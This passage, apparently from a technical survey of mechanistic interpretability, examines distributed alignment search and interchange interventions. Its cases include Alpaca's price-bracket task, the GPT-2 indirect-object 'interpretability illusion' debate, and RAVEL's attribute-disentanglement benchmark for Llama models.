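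The maps for mid-point distance and bracket identity are diffuse. Some cells stand out, such as those at the last token, but every position scores somewhat above the bottom of the scale. Wu and colleagues take a structured pattern as a sign of a correct hypothesis, which is reasonable because a network that uses a variable has to compute it somewhere and then pass it on. But their evidence is four heat maps, and the two structured ones share a variable.

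The sweep also put the two losing hypotheses at a disadvantage, because the numbers that define the bracket come earlier in the prompt than any token it covered. If Alpaca keeps the bounds at their own tokens and compares them with the price through attention, this search could not find them. As with the first object in the equality network, one could transfer the bracket perfectly by replacing its tokens in the input. So the low scores are evidence against Alpaca carrying the whole bracket forward to a single later token, but we can infer little from them about how it represents the bracket before that.

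The follow-up tutorial *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms* (Wu, Du and Pimentel, 2023) tries bracket identity again at layer 15 and the last token. But its script trains the swap at token 81 and tests it at token 75, so the printed accuracy of 0.68 doesn't show whether the hypothesis fails at the site where the search took place.

The tutorial's main experiment swaps conflicting values into two good sites, tokens 75 and 80 at layer 15. One value comes from a source whose price is above its lower bound, and the other from a source whose price is below. Alpaca's answer then matches the value swapped in at token 75. Yet in the tutorial that reproduces the paper's result, swapping token 80 alone gives the predicted answer on 96% of test pairs, although token 75 keeps the base's value. A value swapped in at token 80 evidently overrides the base's value at token 75, but not a value swapped in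 there.

If token 75 simply had more influence on the answer than token 80, the swap at token 80 alone should have failed much more often. One possible explanation is that each search trains its swap to overcome all the information from the base input that remains in the rest of the network. The swapped values may then influence the answer more strongly than the network's usual values do. In that case, a high IIA would show that a site can control the answer, but not that the network normally relies on it. The result needs more tests, according to the tutorial, and it comes from a single layer and pair of tokens.

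### What an IIA of 0.90 is worth

The table gives the highest IIA over all layers and tokens for each hypothesis, with the best of three seeds, and the approximate score of a random rotation.

| High-level model | Variable the search looks for | Peak IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Price above lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Both boundary checks | 0.86 | 0.50 |
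| Mid-point distance | Middle of the bracket | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | Both bounds as one variable | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Picking the best of dozens of sites inflates these peaks a little. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of an IIA near 0.9 is about one percentage point, so the selection might add two or three points. That is far too little to explain the 14-point gap between the weaker boundary hypothesis and the stronger of the other two. The gap is larger when measured as gain over a random rotation, which is 40 and 36 points for the boundary hypotheses and 10 and 12 for the others.

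The random-rotation baseline keeps the learned width of a few hundred dimensions but replaces the learned directions with random ones. At layer 10 and token 75, this lowers the IIA for left and right boundary from 0.83 to 0.53. The score therefore depends on which directions are swapped, not just how many.

The random-subspace baseline is fairly easy to beat. For a random subspace of rank k, the average of VVᵀ is (k/d) times the identity matrix. With k at 5 to 10% of d, the swap on average moves any given feature only 5 to 10% of the way from its base value to its source value. This is close to no intervention, so the score mostly reflects how often the model's answer to the base input already matches the prediction. The baseline also doesn't show how high a trained search can score when there is nothing to find. On an untrained LLaMA, the search reached up to 69%, close to the peaks of the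 two losing hypotheses.

The left-boundary score of 0.90 is also higher than Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85. This is odd, because a swap that only transfers Alpaca's own version of the variable should carry over some of Alpaca's mistakes, which the high-level model never makes. Wu and colleagues suggest that interventions occasionally put Alpaca in a better state.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) suggests a less favorable explanation, that the loss rewards the search for doing more than transferring a variable. The paper compares trained subspaces with whole-vector patching at the readout, which reproduces the network's accuracy on the source inputs. Whole-vector patching has a median accuracy between 0.93 and 0.97, depending on the model. DAS gets 0.96 to 1.00 with the usual cross-entropy loss and 0.86 to 0.94 with a squared-error loss.

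Cross-entropy keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, even beyond the probability that the source's full activation would give it. A search can therefore find directions that push towards the right answer more strongly than the network normally does. This may explain some of Alpaca's extra five points. The choice of inputs may also explain some, since the paper measures task accuracy on randomly drawn prices and bounds but generates the counterfactual pairs by a separate procedure. In Wu's tutorial, the model scores 92% on the task and 96% after the swap.

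Wu and colleagues also tested left and right boundary on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca gets wrong. The peak IIA was 0.71, which they note is far above the task accuracy, zero on these inputs by design. But zero is too low a baseline, because a network whose wrong answer didn't change after the swap would still pass whenever the predicted answer is the opposite of the base's correct one. The heat map is better evidence. Its correlation with the original is 0.84, so Alpaca probably uses much the same sites when it makes mistakes. On inputs that it gets right, the peak is 0.88 and the correlation 0.99.

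### Changing the prompt after training

A subspace with a million free parameters could easily depend on details of the training prompts, so Wu and colleagues froze the learned rotations and changed the prompt in three ways. The table shows the correlation between each new heat map and the original one for the same hypothesis.

| Test | Task accuracy | Peak IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training bracket, 5.49 to 8.49 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
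| New bracket, 2.51 to 5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant sentence before the prompt | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" as answers | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| The same, without the top three layers at the last token | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

For the bracket test, which covers only the left boundary, the authors retrained the search on a single fixed bracket. A price of 4.00 is below the lower bound in training but above it in the new bracket. A subspace that encoded a fixed price cut-off would fail on such cases, but the peak IIA doesn't drop. This is good evidence that the subspace holds the result of the comparison.

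For the second test, GPT-4 wrote twenty short sentences such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams" to put in front of the prompt. The peak for left and right boundary falls only from 0.86 to 0.83, and the heat map hardly changes. The extra words move the price later in the prompt, so the subspace doesn't depend on the price being at a particular distance from the start.

Changing the answers from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False" gives the same peak, but swaps at the last token work less well in the upper layers. By then the network has begun to turn the result of the comparison into a preference for a particular next word. Training a subspace there can find the direction that separates "Yes" from "No", which has little effect on the choice between "True" and "False". At layer 10 and token 75, the activation still holds the boundary checks in a form that works for both versions of the prompt.

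The original pairs couldn't expose this problem. In the equality network, no linear swap at the last hidden layer could get more than 75%, because of how the two variables combine. In the price task, the answer is yes if both checks pass, and a linear readout can compute that by adding a contribution from each check and comparing the total with a threshold. A late subspace that holds the left check's contribution to "Yes" over "No" can therefore pass the swap test even when the predicted answer differs from both original answers. A researcher who chose the layer by IIA alone could easily choose such a site. Testing the frozen rotation with different answer words would reveal the mistake without retraining.

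One weakness of these tests is that each peak is again the maximum over all sites, so the site with 0.83 after a change of prompt may not be the one that had 0.86 before. This is a minor concern for the irrelevant sentences, because the correlation there is 0.99, but a more serious one for the answer words.

### Learned ranks in later work

The 2026 study of pronoun fidelity closely follows the Alpaca recipe. It lowers the temperature from 50 to 0.1 over three epochs and uses the same learning rates, but searches every second layer and only at the response position. It searches six language models for three variables: the pronoun the text gives for a person, the most recent pronoun, and the pronoun the model associates with the person's occupation.

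*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* then freezes each rotation and tests it on datasets designed to isolate the other variables. In Gemma-2-9B, the rotation for the most recent pronoun scores 0.99 on its own dataset and 0.12 and 0.00 on the others. The rotations for the other two variables, however, tend to score alike on the same datasets, and the authors conclude that these behave as one overlapping subspace.

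The study doesn't report the learned widths, so readers can't tell whether the overlap comes from the network or from masks that stayed wide. Two subspaces whose ranks add up to more than d must share at least one direction, whatever the network does. Masks did stay wide in the search for the carry in arithmetic, where the learned rank remained near half the dimension of the space. The choice of layer is also hard to follow for one model, OLMo-2-7B. The layer search selects layers 14, 14 and 16, but the rotations in the transfer test come from layers 8, 6 and 0.

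The widths vary widely among later papers that report them. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used Boundless DAS on GPT-2 in a task about people's names. The mask kept 14.88% of the dimensions for the position of a name and 46.87% for the name itself. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which models copy a token from earlier in the sequence. With a penalty on width and the rank capped at 128, they got about 29 dimensions in a model with 70 million parameters and about 12 in one with 1.4 billion, both with an IIA of 1.0.

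These ranks aren't comparable because the variables, penalties and caps all differ. But a cap does prevent the search from settling at half the space. Mueller and colleagues and *RAVEL* use a fixed rank instead of the mask.

The mask can fail in less visible ways too. When Wu and colleagues searched for both boundary checks at once, they forced the two subspaces to have the same width, so their result can't show whether one check needs more dimensions than the other. The width penalty can also push the boundary below zero. Wu, Du and Pimentel ran a control search at token 78, one of the low-scoring tokens, and its last training batch had 12 of 16 answers right and a total loss of 0.12. The four wrong answers alone add at least 0.17 to the average cross-entropy, since in each case the correct answer had a probability of at most one half. The width term must therefore have been negative, which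 requires a boundary below zero. This does no harm at an empty site, but it makes the total loss misleading. A run that finds nothing can end with a lower loss than a successful one, such as the run at token 80, which ended at 0.35.

Even a mask of a sensible width can create activations that the network never computes on its own. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, repeated the Alpaca search and found that the swapped activations differ from natural ones by more than natural ones differ among themselves.

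This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but not if the unusual activation triggers a pathway that normal inputs don't, because the swap can then produce the predicted answer through that pathway. Grant and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps swapped activations closer to natural ones, which reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. The original search had therefore moved further from natural activations than necessary, and its IIA would not have shown this.

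## Indirect objects in GPT-2 small: when the choice of site misleads

Knowing which pathway normal inputs use helps researchers tell whether a swap works through a different one. They know this pathway for one task in GPT-2 small, an older language model with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. That task therefore became the test case for a dispute about whether DAS can find subspaces that control the answer but play no part in how the network normally computes it.

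### The task and the known pathway

In the indirect object task, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. The opening can also list the names as "John and Mary" without changing the answer.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) builds on a study by Wang and colleagues that traced this behaviour to particular attention heads. With layers numbered from 0, four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream at the last token. The signal mostly encodes the position, first or second, of the name that later heads should not attend to. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the last token. The MLP in layer 8 comes between the two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues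 found that it contributes very little.

The high-level model has one yes-or-no variable, for whether the repeated name came first. Suppose the base begins with "Mary and John", the source begins with "John and Mary", and John is the repeated name in both. The answer to both inputs is Mary. The repeated name comes first in the source, so after the swap the high-level model picks the second name in the base, which is John. A swap that changes nothing and a swap that carries over the source's final answer both still give Mary, so both score close to zero on pairs like this.

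### A sweep over layers, tokens and components

*IOI with DAS* (Wu, 2023), a tutorial for the pyvene library, searches for this variable at rank 1. The main sweep runs 120 searches, covering all 12 layers and the last five tokens of an 18-token prompt, in both the residual stream and the hidden activation of the MLP. The code checks that every prompt has exactly 18 tokens, because otherwise the same position number would refer to different words. This check fails in the published notebook, and the plots come from saved results, so anyone rerunning the notebook should look at the prompt lengths first.

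The scores come from Wu and colleagues' 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, which uses the same sweep. Each search trains on 200 pairs built from two sentence templates and is tested on a third. All sites are at the last token except in the last row.

| Site | IIA |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering layer 8 | 11% |
| Attention output of layer 8 | 48% |
| Residual stream leaving layer 8 | about 70% |
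| Hidden activation of the MLP in layer 8 | 4% |
| Input or output of the MLP, any layer | 0% |
| Any single attention head in layer 8 | 0% |
| All earlier tokens joined together, layer 7 | 3% |

The sweep finds the variable in the same place as the earlier circuit study did. IIA rises from 11% to about 70% within a single layer, which shows how narrow the right site can be. A sweep of every fifth layer, like the one on Alpaca, might well have missed it.

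A single head that scores 0% may still supply part of the signal, because IIA only counts answers that change completely. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 of layer 8 lowers the score of the combined heads the most, and the circuit study had also singled out these two. Yet head 6 alone scores 0%, and the two together score less than 20%.

### How two useless directions can make a useful one

A rank-1 swap along a unit vector v adds (v·(h_source − h_base))v to the base activation. The swap can change the answer only if the source and base activations differ along v and later layers respond to a change along v. Makelov and colleagues point out that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions.

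One direction is "causally disconnected", meaning that it differs between inputs but nothing downstream responds to it. The other is "dormant", meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it hardly varies on normal inputs. Swapping activations along either direction alone does nothing. Swapping along their sum changes the output because it adds part of the difference along the disconnected direction to the dormant one.

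Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons:

(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

Neuron h1 is disconnected because its output weight is zero. Neuron h2 is dormant because it is always zero, although changing it would change the output. Only h3 carries the number to the output. Suppose the base has x = 1, the source has x = 5, and v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations differ by (4, 0, 4). The component of this difference along v is 4/√2, and multiplying it by v gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the base activations gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

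| Part swapped | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h1 and h2 together, rank 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Swapping along v has exactly the same effect as swapping h3, even though h3 still holds the base's value. Both swaps are perfect if judged by the output alone, but the last row shows that the result for v is misleading. The plane spanned by h1 and h2 contains v, yet swapping the whole plane has no effect, because h2 then takes its own value from the source, which is zero.

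If v mixes the two directions at an angle α, the amount written to the dormant direction is proportional to cos α · sin α. This product is largest at 45°, so a search that exploits the effect should find a v with roughly equal parts of both directions.

### The MLP and the residual stream compared

Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons, which a weight matrix W_out maps to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The null space of W_out, the set of directions it maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, so a search at this site covers many disconnected directions.

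Makelov and colleagues trained DAS at rank 1 on the MLP's hidden activation in layer 8 and on the residual stream leaving that layer, both at the last token. They tested it on names, objects, places and a template not used in training. They measured IIA and the logit difference, which is the log odds the model gives the correct name over the repeated one. The table shows how much of this difference each swap removes. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100%, the repeated name tends to have the higher logit.

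| Part swapped | Logit difference removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the MLP activation along one direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, although swapping the entire activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The full swap can't have failed by carrying a second variable along, as it could in the AND network, because the base and source in each test pair differ only in the position of the names. Removing the null-space part of the direction eliminates most of the effect, whereas it should make no difference if the MLP really passes on the variable along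 that direction. The direction's two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split that the argument predicts.

In the residual stream, the same check leaves the effect almost intact. Every direction there affects at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues used a substitute, the 192 dimensions that three name mover heads use to compute their attention patterns. Projecting the DAS direction onto this subspace keeps 91% of its length, compared with about 50% for a random direction.

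Other evidence also supports the residual-stream direction. The gradient of the name movers' attention gives a direction without any training on the model's answers, and its cosine similarity with the DAS direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The heads that write the position signal are also the only heads whose output along the DAS direction depends on the order of the names.

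The DAS direction still has a higher IIA than the whole residual stream, 74.8% against 54.8%. As may have happened with Alpaca, the search could have found a direction that pushes harder towards the predicted name than the source's own activation does, so the higher score need not mean that DAS has isolated the variable better. The direction can still be genuine even if its score is inflated in this way.

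### Does the MLP need to have learned anything?

Makelov and colleagues argue that nearly every MLP between the components that write and read a signal should contain such a direction, even if the MLP hasn't learned the task. The MLP receives the residual stream, so its hidden activations will vary with the signal even if the MLP doesn't use it. And since W_out has full rank, some hidden direction can write whatever the later heads respond to.

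They tested this with random MLP weights, scaled to give outputs of the usual size. Replacing the real MLP might have broken the model, so they left it in place and added only the change that the swap caused in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction that shifted the logit difference even more than the one in the trained MLP. Since random weights haven't been trained to carry the position of a name, this is the best evidence that we can learn little about what the MLP does from a successful swap at this site.

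A higher rank makes the problem somewhat worse. At rank 100, the IIA in the MLP rises from 4% to 13%, and the share of the logit difference removed rises to 62%. A check on these subspaces splits each of the 100 basis vectors into its null-space part and the remainder, then swaps the 200-dimensional subspace spanned by all the parts. This cuts the IIA in the MLP to 2%, as expected from the last row of the toy table. In the residual stream, the same procedure only lowers the IIA from 89% to 86%.

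Overfitting is a separate problem. When the training data had only two names and one template, directions scored much higher on the training data than on the full test set, but they didn't score highly at layers where the normal search found nothing. The direction in the MLP generalises to new names and templates, so a held-out test can't reveal the problem with it.

The paper's other case is factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where, for example, a swap makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. For each of 40 pairs of facts, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for a direction in an MLP that would transfer the answer. The directions often did so, but the effect disappeared without their null-space parts, and swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. This could also explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a rank-1 edit to W_out, succeeds even in layers that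 don't appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 such an edit closely resembles an intervention on a single direction, which again depends on the null space.

### The reply

Wu and colleagues, several of whom helped develop DAS, accept the mathematics, agree that the phenomenon in MLPs will be common, and welcome measures other than IIA, but they reject the word "illusion". The later weights define a null space, while the range of activations depends on the earlier weights, so there is no reason for the two to be perpendicular. In their view, a swap that draws on both reveals a fact about the network's geometry.

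In their main technical argument, they apply the removal check to h3, the direction in the toy network that everyone agrees is right. It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output ignores, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). When the second vector replaces v, the swap raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject a correct direction.

This calculation is flawed because the swap formula needs a unit vector, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling the vector to length one restores the full output of 5 (calculated from the weights). A footnote in the reply wrongly claims that rescaling would make the shortfall larger.

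But the corrected check doesn't support Makelov and colleagues' case in this network either. The output responds only to the direction (0, 2, 1), so removing the null-space part of any vector that affects the output reduces it to that same direction. The misleading vector (1, 1, 0)/√2 therefore also passes the check, with an output of 5. The toy network is a poor test of the check because its normal pathway, h3, runs through the layer being tested. In GPT-2 the signal bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so removing the null-space part can show that the vector contained little else.

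Their objections to the experiments are stronger. They think an IIA of 4.2%, in a model that gets about 91% of the sentences right, suggests that the search found nothing. They add that the logit measure can show a large effect even when no answer changes. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer.

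That example is possible but far from typical for this task. The average logit difference is about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a real loss of confidence. Makelov and colleagues also note that several heads normally share the position signal, so we shouldn't expect one component to flip the answer alone. The direction has a substantial effect, but a researcher judging sites by IIA would not have chosen this one.

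The factual recall experiment is the weakest part of the original paper. Each search trained on a single pair of facts, with no held-out facts for testing. Wu and colleagues say that the implied high-level model just returns the source's answer, and that many directions could fit it. They are right that such a direction explains nothing about how the model recalls facts. But their criticism doesn't explain why the null-space part was essential.

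### What separates the two sides

They disagree about what the toy network computes. Its output can be written as x, carried by h3, with h1 and h2 contributing nothing. It can also be written as x − x + x, where the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes x and the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x. These two contributions cancel on every normal input, but a swap along just one of the directions breaks the cancellation. Wu and colleagues consider both descriptions legitimate because rotating the axes turns one into the other and DAS has no preferred axes.

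Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network, where they say the distinction is artificial. But they argue that a transformer's attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units, and that a rotation that made the MLP's direction look natural would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream. They also find it implausible that every MLP on the route would contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

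The experiment with random weights supports their side, and the reply doesn't discuss it. We could still describe a random MLP as containing two cancelling signals, but we would learn nothing from that about what training produced. "Illusion" is a fair word for the MLP result if the aim is to find which parts of the network produce the answer on normal inputs, though the direction is adequate if the aim is only to find somewhere that an intervention can control the answer. The dispute doesn't affect the result for the residual stream after layer 8, where both groups found the variable with similar scores.

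### How far a swap strays from normal activations

The toy network never produces the activation (3, 2, 1) without intervention, because every input gives (x, 0, x). Swapping coordinates also produced activations outside the disc described earlier. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce an activation outside the normal range if that range is any convex shape other than a box aligned with the swapped axes.

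Grant and colleagues measure the divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. Like Boundless DAS, adding the average difference between two classes and reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder both produce a divergence larger than the distance between two natural sets.

One of their examples of a harmless divergence is a variable that affects later layers only through its sign. A swap may give the variable a size that is unusual given the rest of the activation, but the sign, and so the behaviour, stays the same. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being made. The activation (3, 2, 1) produces the same output as the natural activation (5, 0, 5), so the divergence doesn't undermine a claim about the output as a whole, but it would mislead someone who wanted to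 know which neuron carries the number.

One example of a harmful divergence uses a small ReLU network that separates class A from class B. Adding the average difference between the classes turns a B into an A, but in one case this works only by activating a neuron that is silent for every natural A and B. The network is then extended with a third class, C, and a context input. When that input is 0.8, the altered activation produces the answer C, although no natural activation would do so at that value. Tests in other contexts would not have revealed the problem.

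Distance from the nearest natural activation can't by itself distinguish correct swaps from misleading ones. In the toy network, the correct swap of h3 gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 away from the nearest natural activation. The misleading swap is closer, at 2.4.

The loss term that Grant and colleagues added for Alpaca uses a more specific target. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the variable values the swap should produce. The term penalises the distance and angle between the swapped activation and this average. In the toy network, the target would be (5, 0, 5), and the correct swap would now be closer to it than the incorrect one, at 4.0 against 4.9. The method needs natural inputs with the right combination of values, and the Alpaca dataset had so few that they had to generate more.

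Grant and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only within the subspaces for the variables. On synthetic data with ten classes, this reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Subspaces trained this way also transferred better to classes that the search had not seen, and the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on those classes. The transfer result is encouraging but comes only from small artificial networks. Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway, and they have no general way to tell which divergences are harmful.

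### Consequences for component, layer and rank

The residual stream is the safest component to search first, because a signal can't bypass a swap there without moving to another token. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching such bottlenecks for this reason. The hidden layer of an MLP is the riskiest choice, because it is wide, most of its directions don't affect the MLP's output, and the signal may bypass it. Anyone with reason to search there should repeat the swap without the null-space part. This check needs no further training.

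A sweep over smaller components, such as attention heads, also needs a graded score like the logit difference, because IIA gave 0% for heads that do contribute to the position signal. The logit difference is more likely than IIA to give a dormant pathway a high score, so it shouldn't be used without the removal check.

Whole-vector patching is most informative for choosing a layer when the pairs differ only in the target variable. If patching the whole activation has no effect on those pairs but patching a trained direction inside it does, the layer is suspect. When the pairs also differ in other ways, the same result is ambiguous. Wu and colleagues searched for the name itself in GPT-2's attention values, before the heads' outputs are mixed, and reached 13% with DAS where whole-vector patching got 0%. They count this as a new finding, but their pairs were random, so whole-vector patching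 may have failed because the vector also carried other information. Testing this would require pairs that differ only in the name.

A higher score at a higher rank isn't good evidence that the variable needs more dimensions. Going from rank 1 to rank 100 in the residual stream raised IIA from 75% to 89% for a variable with only two values. It also raised the share of the logit difference removed from 141% to 190%, while patching the entire source activation removed only 124%. Much of the gain in IIA may come from pushing the output harder towards the predicted name. Comparing the size of the effect with that of whole-vector patching at the same site would show this, whereas someone choosing by IIA alone would pick the larger subspace.

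## Facts about cities and people in Llama models: counterfactual pairs and learned token positions

For GPT-2's name task, Makelov and colleagues could build pairs that differ only in the order of the names, but no city differs from Paris only in its continent. A source city on another continent usually has a different country, language and time zone too, and a single token can carry information about all of them. A search can only learn to separate these facts if its training pairs penalise subspaces that transfer facts other than the target one.

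*RAVEL* is a dataset for testing this separation. It covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each type of entity has four to six attributes. A city has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone, and a laureate has an award year, birth year, country of birth, field and gender. Each type also has 50 to 150 prompt templates for querying these attributes, some written as sentences and others as fragments of JSON. The source prompts also include Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity but contain no query about its attributes. The main experiments use Llama2-7B and keep 2,800 entities, 800 of them cities, on which the model answers 94 to 97% of questions correctly.

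### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Suppose the base is "Paris is in the continent of", the source is "Tokyo is a large city", and the subspace is swapped at the last token of the city's name. If the subspace carries the continent, the swap should change the answer from Europe to Asia. The same swap is then made in a second base, "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French; if it changes to Japanese, the subspace also carries the language.

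*RAVEL* turns these two requirements into scores for each attribute:

- Cause is the share of swaps that give the source's value when the base asks about the target attribute.
- Iso is the share of swaps that leave the base's value in place when the base asks about another attribute, averaged over the other attributes.
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso.

The table applies them to the two prompts about Paris, with continent as the target.

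| What the swap carries from Tokyo | Continent of Paris | Language of Paris | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Europe | French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everything about the city | Asia | Japanese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the language | Europe | Japanese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the continent | Asia | French | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A Disentangle score of 50% is therefore no improvement over doing nothing, which scores about the same. Several methods in *RAVEL* score below 50% on entities outside the training set: directions from principal component analysis score 39.5%, sparse autoencoder features 48.6%, and subspaces found with linear classifiers 48.8%. DAS scores 56.5%, which is only a modest gain.

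### Pairs whose answer must stay the same

Plain DAS trains only on pairs that test the target attribute. In the example, the pairs include "Paris is in the continent of" with the answer Asia, but never the question about language. Any subspace that carries the continent can reach a low loss on such pairs, even if it also carries other attributes, and so can the whole activation. Some pairs in the two-neuron AND network had the same weakness. The loss doesn't penalize a subspace for being large or carrying other attributes, and a larger one may well be easier to find.

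Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which *RAVEL* introduces, adds the missing pairs. For a target attribute A among m attributes, its loss is

L = L_cause(A) + (1/(m − 1)) Σ L_iso(B), summed over every other attribute B

Both terms are cross-entropy losses after a swap. In L_cause the correct answer is the source's value of A, and in L_iso it is the base's value of B. Dividing by m − 1 gives the other attributes combined the same weight as the target attribute.

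The table shows the effect on entities that the search did not train on. All scores are percentages, and each row averages over the attributes of one type.

| Entity type | DAS Cause | DAS Iso | MDAS Cause | MDAS Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 73.0 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 89.8 |
| Nobel laureate | 36.6 | 74.3 | 34.0 | 87.6 |
| Verb | 52.3 | 51.3 | 8.8 | 90.2 |
| Physical object | 38.1 | 84.0 | 33.9 | 88.0 |
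| Occupation | 38.7 | 64.9 | 28.5 | 83.4 |

The new pairs work well for cities, raising Iso by 38 points while lowering Cause by 16. The clearest case is the subspace for a city's country. With plain DAS, it changes the country on 84% of swaps but leaves the other attributes unchanged on only 30%. With MDAS, the figures are 66% and 83%. *RAVEL* selects the rank for each method by its Disentangle score, which already favours plain DAS on Iso. Choosing the rank by IIA on the target attribute alone would probably have given a larger subspace and a lower Iso.

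Cause may have dropped because some of the swaps that succeeded under plain DAS worked by carrying the whole city across, in which case the lower figure is more accurate. Or the extra terms may have made the optimiser settle for a subspace that transfers too little. The second explanation seems right for verbs, where the past-tense swap gives the predicted answer in 92.0% of cases with DAS but only 1.2% with MDAS. A subspace with so little effect can easily reach an Iso of 88.4%, and the Disentangle score for verbs falls slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. It is therefore better to read the Cause and Iso scores separately when using pairs of both kinds.

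Using these pairs also assumes that each attribute is a separate variable, but some attributes aren't logically independent. A country determines its continent, for instance, and most of the time zones in the data begin with the continent's name, as in "Europe/Moscow". If a model moved Paris to Asia and then gave it an Asian time zone, the answer would be sensible, but Iso would count it as a failure. A low Iso may therefore reflect how the network computes its answers, in which case more training wouldn't fix it.

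*RAVEL* finds that country and language are hard to separate, as are latitude and longitude, while language and continent are easier to separate. The same attributes are difficult for all five supervised methods it tests, which suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from the model. Logical dependence between attributes can't fully explain the difficulty, since knowing a city's latitude gives little information about its longitude.

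Mueller and colleagues include a version of the city task in MIB, with continent, country and language as targets. Half of the test pairs ask about the target attribute and half about another. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, list the benchmark's published scores for Llama-3.1-8B at the best layer:

| Part swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
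| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| DAS subspace | 83 | 64 | 70 |

A random subspace scores 62% on continent, presumably because about a quarter of the pairs share a continent and need no change. The DAS score of 64% for country is weak, since it is only 13 points above its random baseline.

Muratore and Mathis also handle the unchanged pairs without writing down any correct answers. If the base prompt asks about the target attribute, the training target is the model's own distribution over answers for the source. Otherwise, it is the model's distribution for the base. This method scores 77%, 63% and 67% on the same three attributes, below DAS each time. The targets are probably poor, since the entry the model gives the highest probability in their list of possible answers is the correct continent on only 43.8% of prompts.

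### New cities and new questions

*RAVEL* has two splits, one that holds out entities, such as cities, and one that holds out question templates. The first puts half of the entities in the training set and a quarter each in the development and test sets, with the same templates in all three. The second divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same.

Plain DAS has nearly the same Disentangle score on unseen entities (56.5%) and unseen templates (57.3%), but its average Cause is 16 points higher on unseen templates and its average Iso is 14 points lower. The Disentangle score for MDAS rises from 60.1% on unseen entities to 65.6% on unseen templates. The table gives Cause for each type and the layer searched.

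| Entity type | Layer | DAS, new entities | DAS, new templates | MDAS, new entities | MDAS, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 16 | 73.0 | 75.3 | 57.1 | 55.4 |
| Nobel laureate | 7 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 34.0 | 51.5 |
| Verb | 7 | 52.3 | 67.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 |
| Physical object | 7 | 38.1 | 65.4 | 33.9 | 61.4 |
| Occupation | 7 | 38.7 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 45.8 |

The split hardly matters for cities, but for the other four entity types, Cause scores are about 20 points lower on new entities with either method. *RAVEL* also searches these four types at layer 7. Its results for a city's country suggest that the choice of layer contributes to this drop, since subspaces from early layers transferred poorly to unseen cities.

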